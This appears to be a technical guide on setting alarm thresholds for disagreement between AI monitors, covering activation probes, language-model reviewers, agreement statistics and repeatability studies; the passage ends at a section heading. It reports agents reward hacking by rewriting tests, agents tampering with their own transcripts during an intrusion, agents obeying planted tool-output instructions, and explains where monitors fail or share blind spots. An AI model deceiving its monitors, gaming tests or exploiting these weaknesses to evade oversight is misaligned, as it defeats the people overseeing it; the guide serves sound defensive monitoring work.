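# Setting alarm thresholds for disagreement between AI monitors

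## Monitors, cross-checks and the two thresholds to be set

An AI monitor is a system that reads another AI system's inputs, outputs, written reasoning or internal activations and scores how suspicious they are. Companies mostly use monitors on agents, language models that carry out long tasks by running code, browsing the web and operating other software. No developer can yet guarantee that an agent will follow its instructions. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, says monitoring should catch mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, but concedes that researchers poorly understand the limits of many monitoring techniques. Monitoring supplements the fixed tests and adversarial audits that OpenAI describes in *How we measure alignment* (2026).

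Developers often cross-check monitors by running two or more on the same cases and comparing their verdicts. If one monitor flags a case and another does not, the disagreement serves as a warning. But monitors also disagree every day for reasons unrelated to misbehaviour, so a developer has to decide how much disagreement to tolerate before anyone reacts.

### What monitors read and return

As a language model processes text, its network produces long lists of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that turns those numbers into a score. In the simplest case the score is a weighted sum, w·a + b, where a is the list of activations at one point in the text, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Developers fit the weights to examples. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) shows one way to find a useful direction among the activations.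 Reward hacking means meeting a task's measure of success without doing what its designer wanted, for instance by stealing the answer key. The company's researchers took simple synthetic code examples, averaged the activations for each kind of behaviour, and subtracted one average from the other. Probing is older than its use in safety. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, traces it to 2016 work by Alain and Bengio, who wanted to know what information a trained model's internal states contained.

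Probes take little extra computation because they use activations the monitored model has already computed. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used linear probes to match the performance of a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with virtually no extra computation.

A language-model reviewer is a second language model instructed to look for trouble in an agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes down as it works), or both. The reviewer returns a score or a verdict. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes this practice as now common. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI was using its GPT-5.4 Thinking model to read internal coding agents' sessions after they ended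 and send suspicious ones to people. Reading everything this way is expensive. Goodfire calls the cost prohibitive, though it has an interest in saying so because it sells interpretability tools, which are an alternative.

Rule-based checks are ordinary code with fixed conditions. A rule might raise an alarm whenever an agent opens a file of passwords or contacts a machine outside an approved list. It returns yes or no, always gives the same answer for the same input, and misses whatever its author did not foresee.

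### Why developers run more than one

One reason to use two monitors is cost. In an arrangement called a cascade, a cheap monitor reads everything and passes the doubtful cases to an expensive one. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) recommends probes for the first stage, since they performed about as well as medium-sized language-model monitors. OpenAI puts probes beneath a model-based reviewer in the layered system described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). A cascade alone is not a cross-check, because if the reviewer reads only what the probe has flagged, nobody finds the cases that the probe passed but the reviewer would have flagged. A cross-check needs both monitors' verdicts on the same cases, or at least on a random sample of them.

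Monitors of different kinds also tend to fail on different cases. *Activation Monitoring* reported in 2024 that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated, and Goodfire's probes caught reward hacking that chain-of-thought monitors missed. But a probe trained on a language model's labels, like those in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), may share that model's blind spots.

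*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) points out that a model's activations are computed from the text it has processed, so an ideal reader with all of that text could do at least as well as any probe. Real reviewers are far from ideal, and some see only part of the text. Any advantage a probe has comes from these limits, and a developer has to measure it on fresh cases. Reviewers may also get worse. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected, which is a reason not to rely on only one kind of monitor.

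### The running example

Suppose a company runs an agent that does 2,000 software tasks a day. An activation probe scores every step of each task, and the highest of these scores becomes the probe's score for the task. When the task ends, a language-model reviewer reads the whole record, including the agent's written reasoning, and gives its own score. Each monitor flags a task when its score passes a cut-off, which the company has set so that the monitor flags 2% of benign tasks (those without misbehaviour).

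If nearly all the work is benign, each monitor flags about 40 innocent tasks a day. The normal number of daily disagreements over benign work lies somewhere between zero, if the monitors always flag the same 40 tasks, and 80, if they never flag the same one. It depends on how strongly their errors are correlated.

The alarm unit in this example is the whole task, because that is what a person has to review when an alarm goes off. The 2% therefore applies to whole tasks. Gao shows how much this choice matters. If a benign task has n steps, and each step independently has a probability p of raising a false alarm, the task raises at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 2% and ten steps, that comes to 18%, or more than 360 tasks a day instead of 40. Steps of the same task are rarely independent, and without that assumption the figure can fall anywhere from 2% to 20%. Collecting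 more scores for single steps does not determine the figure, so the company has to count the tasks that raise false alarms.

### What a disagreement can mean

When the probe flags a task and the reviewer passes it, the reviewer may have missed real misbehaviour, which is what cross-checks are meant to catch. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and according to Goodfire the models tried to tamper with their own transcripts. A false transcript gives a reviewer little to go on, but a probe's evidence comes from the model's computation.

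Monitors may also disagree because one of them is wrong. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) added synthetic material to records of an agent handling bank transfers. Once the records exceeded about 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), standard monitors gave benign runs higher suspicion scores than malicious ones. In the running example, a week of unusually long tasks could fill the list of disagreements with the reviewer's mistakes.

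Monitors may also disagree because the case is unclear, and careful people would disagree about it too. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compared language-model judges with people on 40 messages. Two judges agreed on 35 of them, and on those the people chose the judges' label 31 times. On the 5 messages where the judges disagreed, a third rater settled the label, and the people chose it only twice. Five messages are too few to prove much, but we would expect this result if the judges have trouble with messages that people also find hard. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) points out that pooling several people's ratings into one label hides the disagreement among them, and can make an AI judge seem to match or surpass them. A company that has people settle its monitors' disagreements should keep each person's answer and allow "unclear" as an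 answer.

Some disagreement exists from the first day because two monitors apply different standards. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared a benchmark's own scoring with a language-model judge on 2,160 attempts by agents, including airline and retail tasks. The two agreed on 56.2% of them. Little of the disagreement was due to chance, since the judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time on a second reading. The judge was more lenient in nearly all the disagreements. It passed 929 of the 1,007 attempts that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 that the benchmark passed. These evaluators graded success rather than suspicion, but a cross-check between two monitors this mismatched would report disagreement on nearly half its cases even when nothing was wrong.

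Other innocent causes vary over time. A language-model reviewer usually picks its words partly at random, so it can give a different verdict on a second reading of the same task. Rephrasing the reviewer's instructions can change its scores even if the meaning stays the same. Distribution shift is a change in the traffic, such as when a new team starts giving the agent database work unlike anything in the probe's training examples. Updating the reviewer changes how it scores, and updating the agent changes the activations to which the developer fitted the probe. Benign noise is any variation in scores or verdicts that misbehaviour doesn't cause.

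### The case threshold and the rate threshold

The case threshold is used to decide whether a single task is suspicious. It applies to the score gap, which is the difference between the two monitors' scores after the developer has put both on a common scale. Suppose an agent has to repair a program that fails a test. The probe's score is higher than on 999 in 1,000 benign tasks, the reviewer's score is unremarkable, and the gap crosses the threshold. Someone then has to read the record, and might find that the agent rewrote the test so that it would always pass. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes this as the usual sequence, in which monitors flag transcripts and people judge whether the activity is concerning and choose a response.

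To set this threshold, the company needs score gaps from many independent benign tasks. Gao calculates that a developer needs at least 59 such tasks to certify, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of benign tasks will cross the threshold. At 2,000 tasks a day, 59 tasks arrive within an hour, but stricter limits require far more tasks.

The rate threshold applies to the disagreement rate over a period, here a day, and is meant to show whether the cross-check itself has changed. Suppose the reviewer's supplier updates the underlying model over a weekend. On Monday the number of disagreements rises by half, and it stays there all week. The score gaps are all too modest to cross the case threshold, and anyone who opened one of these records would find ordinary work. The useful response is to run old cases through both monitors again, look up recent updates and check whether the mix of tasks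 has changed. Misbehaviour is still a possible explanation, because an agent that has begun to cut small corners in many tasks could produce the same rise.

Data on daily rates accumulate slowly. A month of traffic contains 60,000 tasks but only 30 daily rates, and the day-to-day variation, including weekends, has to be estimated from those 30. A threshold based on a single day's 2,000 tasks would not account for that variation.

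A high disagreement rate can show that a monitor is bad even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose two monitors give opposite verdicts on 300 of 2,000 tasks. If each task has a right answer, one of them is wrong on each of those 300. Together they have made at least 300 errors, so at least one has made 150 or more. A company that requires each monitor to err on fewer than 100 tasks then knows that at least one has failed, though not which. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) bases alarms on this kind of reasoning and offers them as a way to avoid an endless chain in which every monitor needs another monitor to grade it.

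### The error rates

Four rates describe how well an alarm works. The table gives invented figures for the probe alone on one day of the running example, assuming that 10 of the 2,000 tasks contain misbehaviour.

| | Misbehaviour | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| No alarm | 2 | 1,950 | 1,952 |
| Total | 10 | 1,990 | 2,000 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of benign cases that raise an alarm, in this example 40 of 1,990, or about 2%. For the rate threshold, it is the share of benign days that raise an alarm. The detection rate is the share of cases with real misbehaviour that raise an alarm, 8 of 10. The base rate is the share of all cases that contain misbehaviour, 10 of 2,000, or 0.5%. Precision is the share of alarms that correspond to real misbehaviour, 8 of 48, or one in six.

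A company can estimate the false-alarm rate from traffic that it presumes is benign. It needs cases of known misbehaviour to estimate the detection rate, and it usually has to stage them. The base rate of misbehaviour is the hardest of the three to estimate. The presumption that ordinary traffic is benign can also be badly wrong. Goodfire, for example, found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs across three open models and three common benchmarks.

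Published results often summarise a monitor by its AUROC, the probability that a random case of misbehaviour scores higher than a random benign one. AUROC measures ranking and does not depend on a threshold. Gao tested a probe on an agent that had read planted instructions in a tool's output. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions on at least one of ten attempts. Two of the monitors in the same test raised false alarms on 18.7% and 20.0% of cases at thresholds meant to allow 10%. A company choosing monitors for a cross-check should ask for the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at the threshold it will use, on tasks like its own.

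### The order of work

The company first chooses a measure of disagreement and predicts its normal level, then measures the benign noise in its own traffic. It uses these figures to set the case threshold and the rate threshold, allowing for how rare misbehaviour is and how many alarms its staff can read. It then watches the disagreement rate daily. When the rate changes, the company finds out which monitor changed, or whether the tasks did. After a legitimate change, such as an update, it resets the baseline, the reference data from which it estimates normal disagreement. Finally, it works out how much misbehaviour could go unnoticed within the disagreement it tolerates, including misbehaviour by an agent trying to stay below the thresholds.

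## Choosing a measure of disagreement and predicting its normal level

In the running example, each monitor flags about 40 benign tasks a day, so the two can disagree on anywhere from zero to 80 tasks. Before the company sets a threshold, it has to choose what to count and narrow that range. It can predict the normal number of disagreements from each monitor's flag rate and the correlation between their flags.

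### Counting disagreements, and in which direction

The simplest measure is the disagreement rate, the share of tasks that exactly one monitor flags. It needs no labels and no common scale for the monitors' scores. But a single total can hide a serious change. Suppose the monitors normally disagree on 47 tasks a day, and then a software fault makes the reviewer pass everything. The probe still flags its 40 tasks, so disagreements fall from 47 to 40. An alarm that responds only to high rates would miss the fault.

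Splitting the disagreement count by which monitor raised the flag reveals the fault. On a normal day, the probe alone flags about 24 tasks and the reviewer alone flags about 24. After the fault, the counts are 40 and zero. The difference between these two counts equals the difference between the monitors' total flags, because the tasks that both flag cancel out. A lopsided split therefore means one monitor is stricter than the other, as in the earlier comparison of a benchmark with a lenient judge. The company should record both counts and treat unusually low ones as seriously as high ones.

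### Score gaps and why raw scores cannot be subtracted

A flag discards most of the information in a score. The score gap keeps that information, but only if both scores are on the same scale, and two scores between 0 and 1 may not be. Suppose the probe exceeds 0.30 on only 1% of benign tasks, while the reviewer gives 0.60 or more to half of them. If a task scores 0.30 on the probe and 0.60 on the reviewer, subtracting the scores makes the reviewer look more suspicious of the task, even though 0.60 is an ordinary score for the reviewer and 0.30 is rare for the probe.

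Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave several automatic judges the same written criteria. On a set of learners' essays, human raters put 36.3% of their ratings in the top two levels, while none of the five judges in the main comparison put more than 4.2% there. Adjusting a judge's scores by a constant would not always correct such a gap. One judge scored below the human raters on some datasets and above them on others, so a correction fitted to one kind of work can be wrong for the next.

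A safer method is to replace each score with the share of benign baseline tasks that scored at least as high. The task above becomes 1% on the probe and 50% on the reviewer. The difference between one in 100 and one in 1,000 matters for alarms, but it is less than one percentile point. Taking logarithms preserves it. On the scale −log₁₀(share), the probe's score is 2, the reviewer's is 0.3 and the gap is 1.7. The method works badly if the reviewer returns whole numbers from 0 to 10, because hundreds of tasks will tie. Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, avoided ties by asking each monitor a yes-or-no question and using the difference between the model's internal scores for the two answers.

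Bland and Altman's limits of agreement are a standard tool in medicine for comparing two numerical measurements. An analyst calculates the difference between the two measurements on every case, then sets limits 1.96 standard deviations above and below the mean difference. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 95% of cases fall within these limits. The accompanying plot of differences against averages shows whether one monitor tends to give higher values than the other.

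The limits themselves are poorly suited to monitors. *Use of clinical tolerance limits for assessing agreement* warns of trouble when the bias grows with the quantity measured or when the size of the errors varies. Monitors whose scores agree on ordinary tasks but differ widely on suspicious ones would have both problems. *The Bland-Altman method should not be used* describes a simulation in which one method read progressively lower than the other as the true value rose, but the analysis showed no such trend. Even if the limits worked perfectly, 5% of 2,000 daily tasks would fall outside them, and 100 alarms a day is too many. The company can use the plot to look for bias and set its case threshold another way.

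### Why Cohen's kappa collapses when flags are rare

Researchers who compare raters often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of cases on which the raters agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept its own flag rate but they flagged independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

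When nearly every task is harmless, two monitors agree on most tasks just because they both flag very few. Pₑ is then close to 1, and a small number of disagreements determines the result. In every row of this table, the monitors disagree on 60 of 2,000 tasks and agree on the other 97%.

| Tasks each monitor flags | Tasks both flag | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 970 | 50.0% | 0.94 |
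| 200 | 170 | 82.0% | 0.83 |
| 40 | 10 | 96.1% | 0.23 |
| 30 | 0 | 97.0% | −0.02 |

Kappa can also fall when misbehaviour is rarer, even if neither monitor has changed. For example, two monitors might each catch 80% of misbehaviour and flag 2% of benign tasks, with independent errors. On a test set in which half the tasks contain misbehaviour, they agree on 82% of tasks and kappa is 0.63. On live traffic with misbehaviour in 0.5% of tasks, they agree on 96% and kappa is 0.13. A company that validated its monitors on a balanced test set and then computed kappa in production might wrongly conclude that something had broken.

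*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their permissions, reports a kappa of 0.85 between a language-model judge and human annotators on one kind of violation, improper reading of files. On two kinds that the agents rarely committed, kappa was −0.01 and −0.02, even though raw agreement was high. The paper attributes these low values to the paradox that Feinstein and Cicchetti described in 1990.

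*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out for this reason and reports raw agreement with two other coefficients, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. Neither helps much here. For two possible verdicts, PABAK is 1 − 2d, where d is the disagreement rate, so it equals 0.94 in every row of the table. AC1 is about 0.97 in the bottom row, even though the monitors share no flags there.

Kappa usefully reflects how far the monitors' flags overlap, but a company can measure that more directly. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) shows that once the flag rates are fixed, kappa and the disagreement rate carry the same information. It is better to keep separate counts of the tasks that both monitors flag, that only the probe flags, that only the reviewer flags, and that neither flags. Anyone can compute any coefficient from these four counts later.

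### Predicting the normal number

Let a be the share of benign tasks that the probe flags, b the share that the reviewer flags, and p the share that both flag. The probe alone flags a − p and the reviewer alone flags b − p, so the expected disagreement rate is d = a + b − 2p.

If the monitors flagged independently, p would equal ab. The phi coefficient, φ, measures how far they depart from that. It is the ordinary correlation between two lists of ones and zeros, one for each monitor:

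φ = (p − ab) / √(a(1−a)b(1−b))

Solving for p and substituting gives the formula the company needs:

d = a + b − 2[ab + φ√(a(1−a)b(1−b))]

With a = b = 2%, this reduces to d = 3.92% × (1 − φ). Over 2,000 benign tasks it predicts the following.

| φ | Disagreement rate | Disagreements a day | Tasks both flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.92% | 78 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 3.14% | 63 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 2.35% | 47 | 16 |
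| 0.6 | 1.57% | 31 | 24 |
| 0.8 | 0.78% | 16 | 32 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 40 |

The formula can also be used to calculate φ from the flag rates and the observed disagreement. If each monitor flags 40 tasks and they disagree on 60, φ is 0.23. Kappa in the earlier table has the same value, because the two coefficients are equal when both monitors flag at the same rate.

Unequal flag rates raise disagreement whatever the correlation. If the reviewer flagged 5% of tasks and the probe 2%, they would disagree on at least 60 tasks a day, and φ could not exceed 0.62. At φ = 0.4, they would be expected to disagree on 87. Some of that disagreement would come only from where the company had set the cut-offs, which is a good reason to give both monitors the same flag rate on benign work.

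φ can be positive even if the monitors share no defect. Suppose 100 of the day's tasks are database migrations, which look alarming even when they are harmless. Each monitor flags 40% of the migrations, independently of the other, and nothing else. Each then flags 40 tasks, including 16 that both flag, so they disagree on 48 and φ is 0.39. If the number of migrations doubled, so would the number of disagreements, with no change in either monitor. The company should therefore compute a, b and φ separately for its main kinds of task and add up the predictions.

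### Why correlation makes a cross-check quieter and less informative

At φ = 0.4, the company's staff see about 31 fewer disagreements a day on benign tasks than at φ = 0. But whatever makes two monitors raise the same false alarms may also make them miss the same misbehaviour, and the monitors don't disagree when both miss it.

Suppose the reviewer and the probe each miss 20% of the tasks that contain misbehaviour. If their misses are independent, 4% of these tasks get past both monitors, and the probe catches 80% of what the reviewer misses. If their misses have a correlation of 0.4, 10.4% get past both, and the probe catches only 48% of what the reviewer misses, even though each monitor's own detection rate is still 80%.

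The company can estimate the correlation on benign tasks from ordinary traffic, as long as nearly all of it is benign. It needs staged cases to estimate the correlation on misbehaviour, and it should not assume that the two correlations are equal.

A common summary for larger groups is the effective number of monitors, which comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. For k monitors whose errors have an average correlation of φ̄, it equals k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄). Two monitors with a correlation of 0.4 are equivalent to 1.43 independent ones. As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/φ̄, so at this correlation no group, however large, is equivalent to more than 2.5 independent monitors.

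### Nine judges worth about two

The value of 0.4 is close to the one Kohli measured in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (May 2026). Kohli tested nine language models from seven families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and answered in one word whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled every pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. Kohli chose equal numbers of pairs with high, moderate and low agreement among these people.

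For each of the 36 pairs of judges, Kohli computed the correlation (φ) between their errors. The mean was 0.391, with a range from 0.161 to 0.603, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation of judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes, the majority was right about 94% of the time.

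All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). If judges of this quality had made errors independently, they would have been wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous items. A cross-check built from all nine models would not have flagged any of those 29 errors.

Kohli found few ways around the problem. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Letting the judges reason in writing before answering raised the correlation to 0.456. Choosing judges from different companies did little, since the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hard items explain part of the correlation, as the migrations did above, but allowing for how much people disagreed on each item accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between the real panel and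 the simulated independent one.

These figures may not apply to agents. Judging whether one sentence implies another is very different from reading an agent's record, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. The judges also date from 2024 and 2025.

The effect persists in newer models. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) repeated the measurement in September with 32 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, on the same task and two related ones. By Kohli's measure, the 32 models were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 independent votes. When the researchers compared the models' answers with the whole spread of human labels instead of a single correct label, the answers were as varied as those of 4.2 to 6.5 people. The figure near two is the relevant one for flags because a monitor's verdict is either right or wrong.

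Using monitors with different designs may not make their errors independent either. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two "decision models", which return probabilities over fixed answers and write no text, with language-model judges that reason before answering. For each decision model, they took the 12 most confident errors in each of seven datasets and measured how often three language models made the same error. The rate was 96.0% for Jev, compared with 50.3% if errors were independent, and 86.5% for Perplexity's Decider, compared with 47.9%.

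But both kinds of judge in that experiment read the same text, and an activation probe doesn't work from the text directly. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested probes on language models that answer financial questions. Among answers that a model repeated in all eight attempts, the probes identified the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best single output signal. The advantage disappeared when the researchers moved a probe from one set of financial questions to another. This is some evidence that a probe catches errors invisible in the output, but not enough to assume φ = 0. Until the company has measured its own monitors, 0.4 is a reasonable guess for φ, and 47 to 78 disagreements a day is a reasonable range to expect.

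### Several different monitors or one good one

If the second monitor adds so little independent information, the company might do better to spend all its money on the first.

Some of the best evidence for panels comes from Amazon. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges, made from seven model families with three prompts each, check 12,726 product descriptions. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so all 21 were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the majority was still more accurate than any single judge. Three families with one prompt each scored 91.8%, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts. A human expert audited 100 of the unanimous verdicts and overturned none. That contrasts with Kohli's 9.1%, but the right answer is usually clear from a product description, and the audit covered only cases where the judges also agreed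 with the label the data's generator had assigned. Zero errors in 100 is also compatible with a true error rate of up to 3%.

The effective number of votes can also understate what an unusual monitor contributes. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) replaced one vote in a panel judging computer code with the result of running tests. The effective number hardly changed, but accuracy rose by 10 to 23 percentage points on the items that a single vote decided. Accuracy stayed the same on all other items, because one vote could not change their outcome. With two monitors, every disagreement is a tied vote, so a different kind of evidence should help most when they disagree.

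In contrast, Kohli's best judge matched or beat the panel on every dataset, and Rao and Callison-Burch found no jury that clearly beat the best single judge. Jha compared 24 openly available models as monitors of code written by another AI system. The better a monitor was at the task, the more it agreed with the others (a rank correlation of 0.84). Good monitors agreed because they found the same real problems, while weak ones made different mistakes. Combining monitors helped less as the members improved, and no method of choosing a panel by the correlations between its members beat the best single monitor on new data.

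Jha's result is a reason not to choose a second monitor just because it has a low correlation with the first. A program that flagged 2% of tasks at random would have φ = 0 with any monitor, but it would add 78 disagreements a day and no useful information.

The monitors' purpose also matters. One excellent monitor may reach verdicts better than a voting panel, but a cross-check needs a second monitor so that disagreement can give a warning if an update makes one of them worse. Kohli points out that finding the best monitor also requires labelled cases. A sensible approach is to pick the monitor that does best on staged misbehaviour, then pair it with the candidate that catches the largest share of what the first one misses, at the same false-alarm rate. In the example above, that share was 80% or 48%, depending on the correlation.

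### Proving from the counts alone that a monitor has failed

The 300 opposite verdicts in the earlier case proved that one monitor had failed a standard for overall accuracy, but overall accuracy is a weak standard when misbehaviour is rare. If 10 of 2,000 tasks contain misbehaviour, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99.5% of the time.

Andrés Corrada-Emmanuel's "no-knowledge alarms" therefore use a separate requirement for each kind of case. The method tries every possible answer key, and if none would let all the monitors meet the requirements, at least one monitor has failed. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) considers two classifiers that flag 60 and 20 of 100 items, and requires each to be right on more than half of the bad items and more than half of the good ones. If 60 items are bad, the classifier with 20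 flags has caught at most a third of them and fails. But if 30 are bad, both could pass, so these counts don't show that either has failed. Counts of 60 and 10 would show that at least one had failed, because the first classifier could pass only if more than 20 items were bad, and the second only if fewer than 20 were.

The same reasoning works with requirements that suit the running example. Suppose each monitor must catch at least 80% of each day's misbehaviour and flag at most 2% of that day's benign tasks. One day the probe flags 90 tasks and the reviewer flags 30.

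- If the probe meets its requirement, no more than 40 of its flags are false. The other 50 or more must be real, and the exact calculation, 90 ≤ Q + 0.02(2,000 − Q), puts the number of tasks with misbehaviour, Q, at 52 or more.
- If the reviewer meets its requirement, its 30 flags include at least 80% of the misbehaviour, so Q is at most 37.

Q cannot be both, so at least one monitor fell short that day. This can be established without reading any records, but someone will have to read some to find out which monitor it was. The proof covers only that day's tasks, and a probe with a long-run false-alarm rate of 2% will exceed 2% on some days by chance.

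The method also works when graders can give more than two verdicts. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) gives an example with 25 comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers, graded by GPT-4 and by a vote among a benchmark's creators. One grader preferred answer A 5 times and answer B 10 times, and called 10 ties. The other preferred A 4 times and B 18 times, and called 3 ties. To pass, each grader must be right on more than two-thirds of the cases of each kind (A better, B better or tied). The grader that chose A 4 times can pass only if A was truly better at most 5 times, and its 3 ties allow at most 4 true ties. The other grader's 10 verdicts for B allow at most 14 cases in which B was better. These limits add up to 23, but there were 25 comparisons, so at least one grader failed.

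The paper also concludes that the graders cannot both have exceeded even 50%, and *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* puts the limit at 46%. The published counts do not support either figure. If A was truly better 6 times and B 15 times, with 4 ties, one grader could have been right on 5, 10 and 4 of these, and the other on 4, 15 and 3. Both graders would then have been right at least two-thirds of the time in every category. A company that builds such an alarm should have its program print an answer key that satisfies the requirement whenever one exists, so that a person can check it.

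These alarms cannot detect errors that both monitors share. If the probe and the reviewer flag the same 40 harmless tasks and miss the same 10 harmful ones, their verdicts are identical and consistent with both being perfectly accurate. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the same danger in medicine, where measures of agreement cannot separate accurate evaluation from "shared ignorance". The company can find such errors only by running both monitors on cases whose answers it already knows.

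## Measuring how much monitors disagree for innocent reasons

The expected range of 47 to 78 disagreements a day comes from correlations that researchers measured on other monitors, so the company needs a figure for its own monitors. It also needs to know where the disagreements come from, because some would disappear if the reviewer read the task again, while others would recur every time. Factories have a similar problem with their measuring instruments, and their method needs few changes to work for monitors.

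### A repeatability study for monitors

When a factory measures parts with a gauge, some of the variation in the readings comes from the parts and some from the gauge and the people using it. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Measurement Systems Analysis (MSA)* (2017) distinguishes two kinds of measurement noise. Repeatability is the variation when one person measures the same object repeatedly under the same conditions. Reproducibility is the variation between the averages that different people get on the same objects. *How Does Standard Gage R&R Measure Up?* (Martz and Smith, 2014) describes the usual design, in which three operators each measure ten parts twice.

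For monitors, a recorded task takes the place of the part. The agent must not do the task again, because it would produce a different record and the monitors would be scoring a new case. The company takes a set of benign records and changes one thing at a time:

- **Nothing.** Both monitors score the same record again with the same settings.
- **The wording of the content.** A language model rephrases the user's request and the agent's prose. It leaves commands, code and results alone, since changing those would change what the agent did.
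- **The wording of the monitor's prompt.** The reviewer gets the same instructions in different words. The probe has no prompt, so only the reviewer's score can move.
- **The traffic.** The monitors score other benign tasks, first of the same kind and then of a different kind.

Someone has to check that the rewordings keep the original meaning. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, three annotators had to agree that each rewritten safety policy matched the original on six points, including its scope and its exceptions. They accepted 97% of the rewrites at the first attempt.

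The company could use 100 tasks, 25 from each of four kinds of work, and run each task twice with every combination of two content wordings and six prompts. The reviewer would produce 2,400 readings, a little more than a normal day's load. JMP's *About the Gauge R&R Method* (2026) recommends sampling parts across the whole range of sizes. The equivalent here is to include tasks that score near the monitors' cut-offs. A random 100 would contain about two that the reviewer flags. If the company oversamples borderline tasks, it has to give them less weight when it calculates averages for its ordinary traffic.

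### From differences to shares

The model behind the study treats each score gap as a sum:

gap = overall average + kind of work + task + content wording + prompt + run

Each term after the average is a random amount that varies with the kind of work, task, wording, prompt or run. If the terms are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the gap.

The company isolates the run term by scoring a task twice without changing anything and subtracting one reading from the other. Everything else cancels, so the company doesn't need to know the right score. In an invented example, the gap between monitors is 0.9 the first time and 1.1 the second, so the squared difference is 0.04. Both readings contain run noise, so the task's estimate of the run variance is half of that, 0.02. The company averages these estimates over all tasks. It then does the same with pairs of readings that also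 differ in content wording, then pairs that also differ in prompt, and so on. Each increase in the average is the contribution of whatever changed last.

| What differs between the two readings | Half the mean squared difference | Newly added source | Its variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run only | 0.030 | Run | 0.030 | 12% |
| Also content wording | 0.040 | Content wording | 0.010 | 4% |
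| Also prompt | 0.080 | Prompt | 0.040 | 16% |
| Also task | 0.200 | Task | 0.120 | 48% |
| Also kind of work | 0.250 | Kind of work | 0.050 | 20% |

Nearly half the variance in the score gap comes from differences between tasks. A factory gauge is meant to detect differences between parts, but when all the tasks are benign, the differences between them are also noise. For example, if an agent deletes a large folder of old logs as instructed, the reviewer might score the deletion as alarming on every reading, while the probe never does.

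Some of this lasting disagreement may be predictable. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through a simulated study in which language models, unlike human raters, gave extra credit for length. Length explained 20% of the variation in the difference between the models' scores and the humans' scores. If the company finds that the gaps between its monitors also vary with task length, it can correct for length before setting a threshold.

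The prompt affects disagreement in two ways. It raises or lowers every gap by the same amount, which stays constant until somebody edits the prompt. It also affects the gaps on some tasks more than others, and the company can't distinguish this effect from the task term while it uses a single prompt.

Estimates based on a few prompts or a few kinds of work are rough. Using four prompts, Kishore estimated the variance in general strictness between prompts at 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends using six to ten prompts.

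Percentages are also hard to compare between studies because they depend on how varied the cases are, so the company should keep the variances themselves. The variances in *CyclicJudge* (2026) imply that differences between questions account for 36% of the variation in judges' scores for a Qwen model's answers, but only 24% for a Claude model's, which scored higher and more evenly.

### Why an identical request gets a different answer

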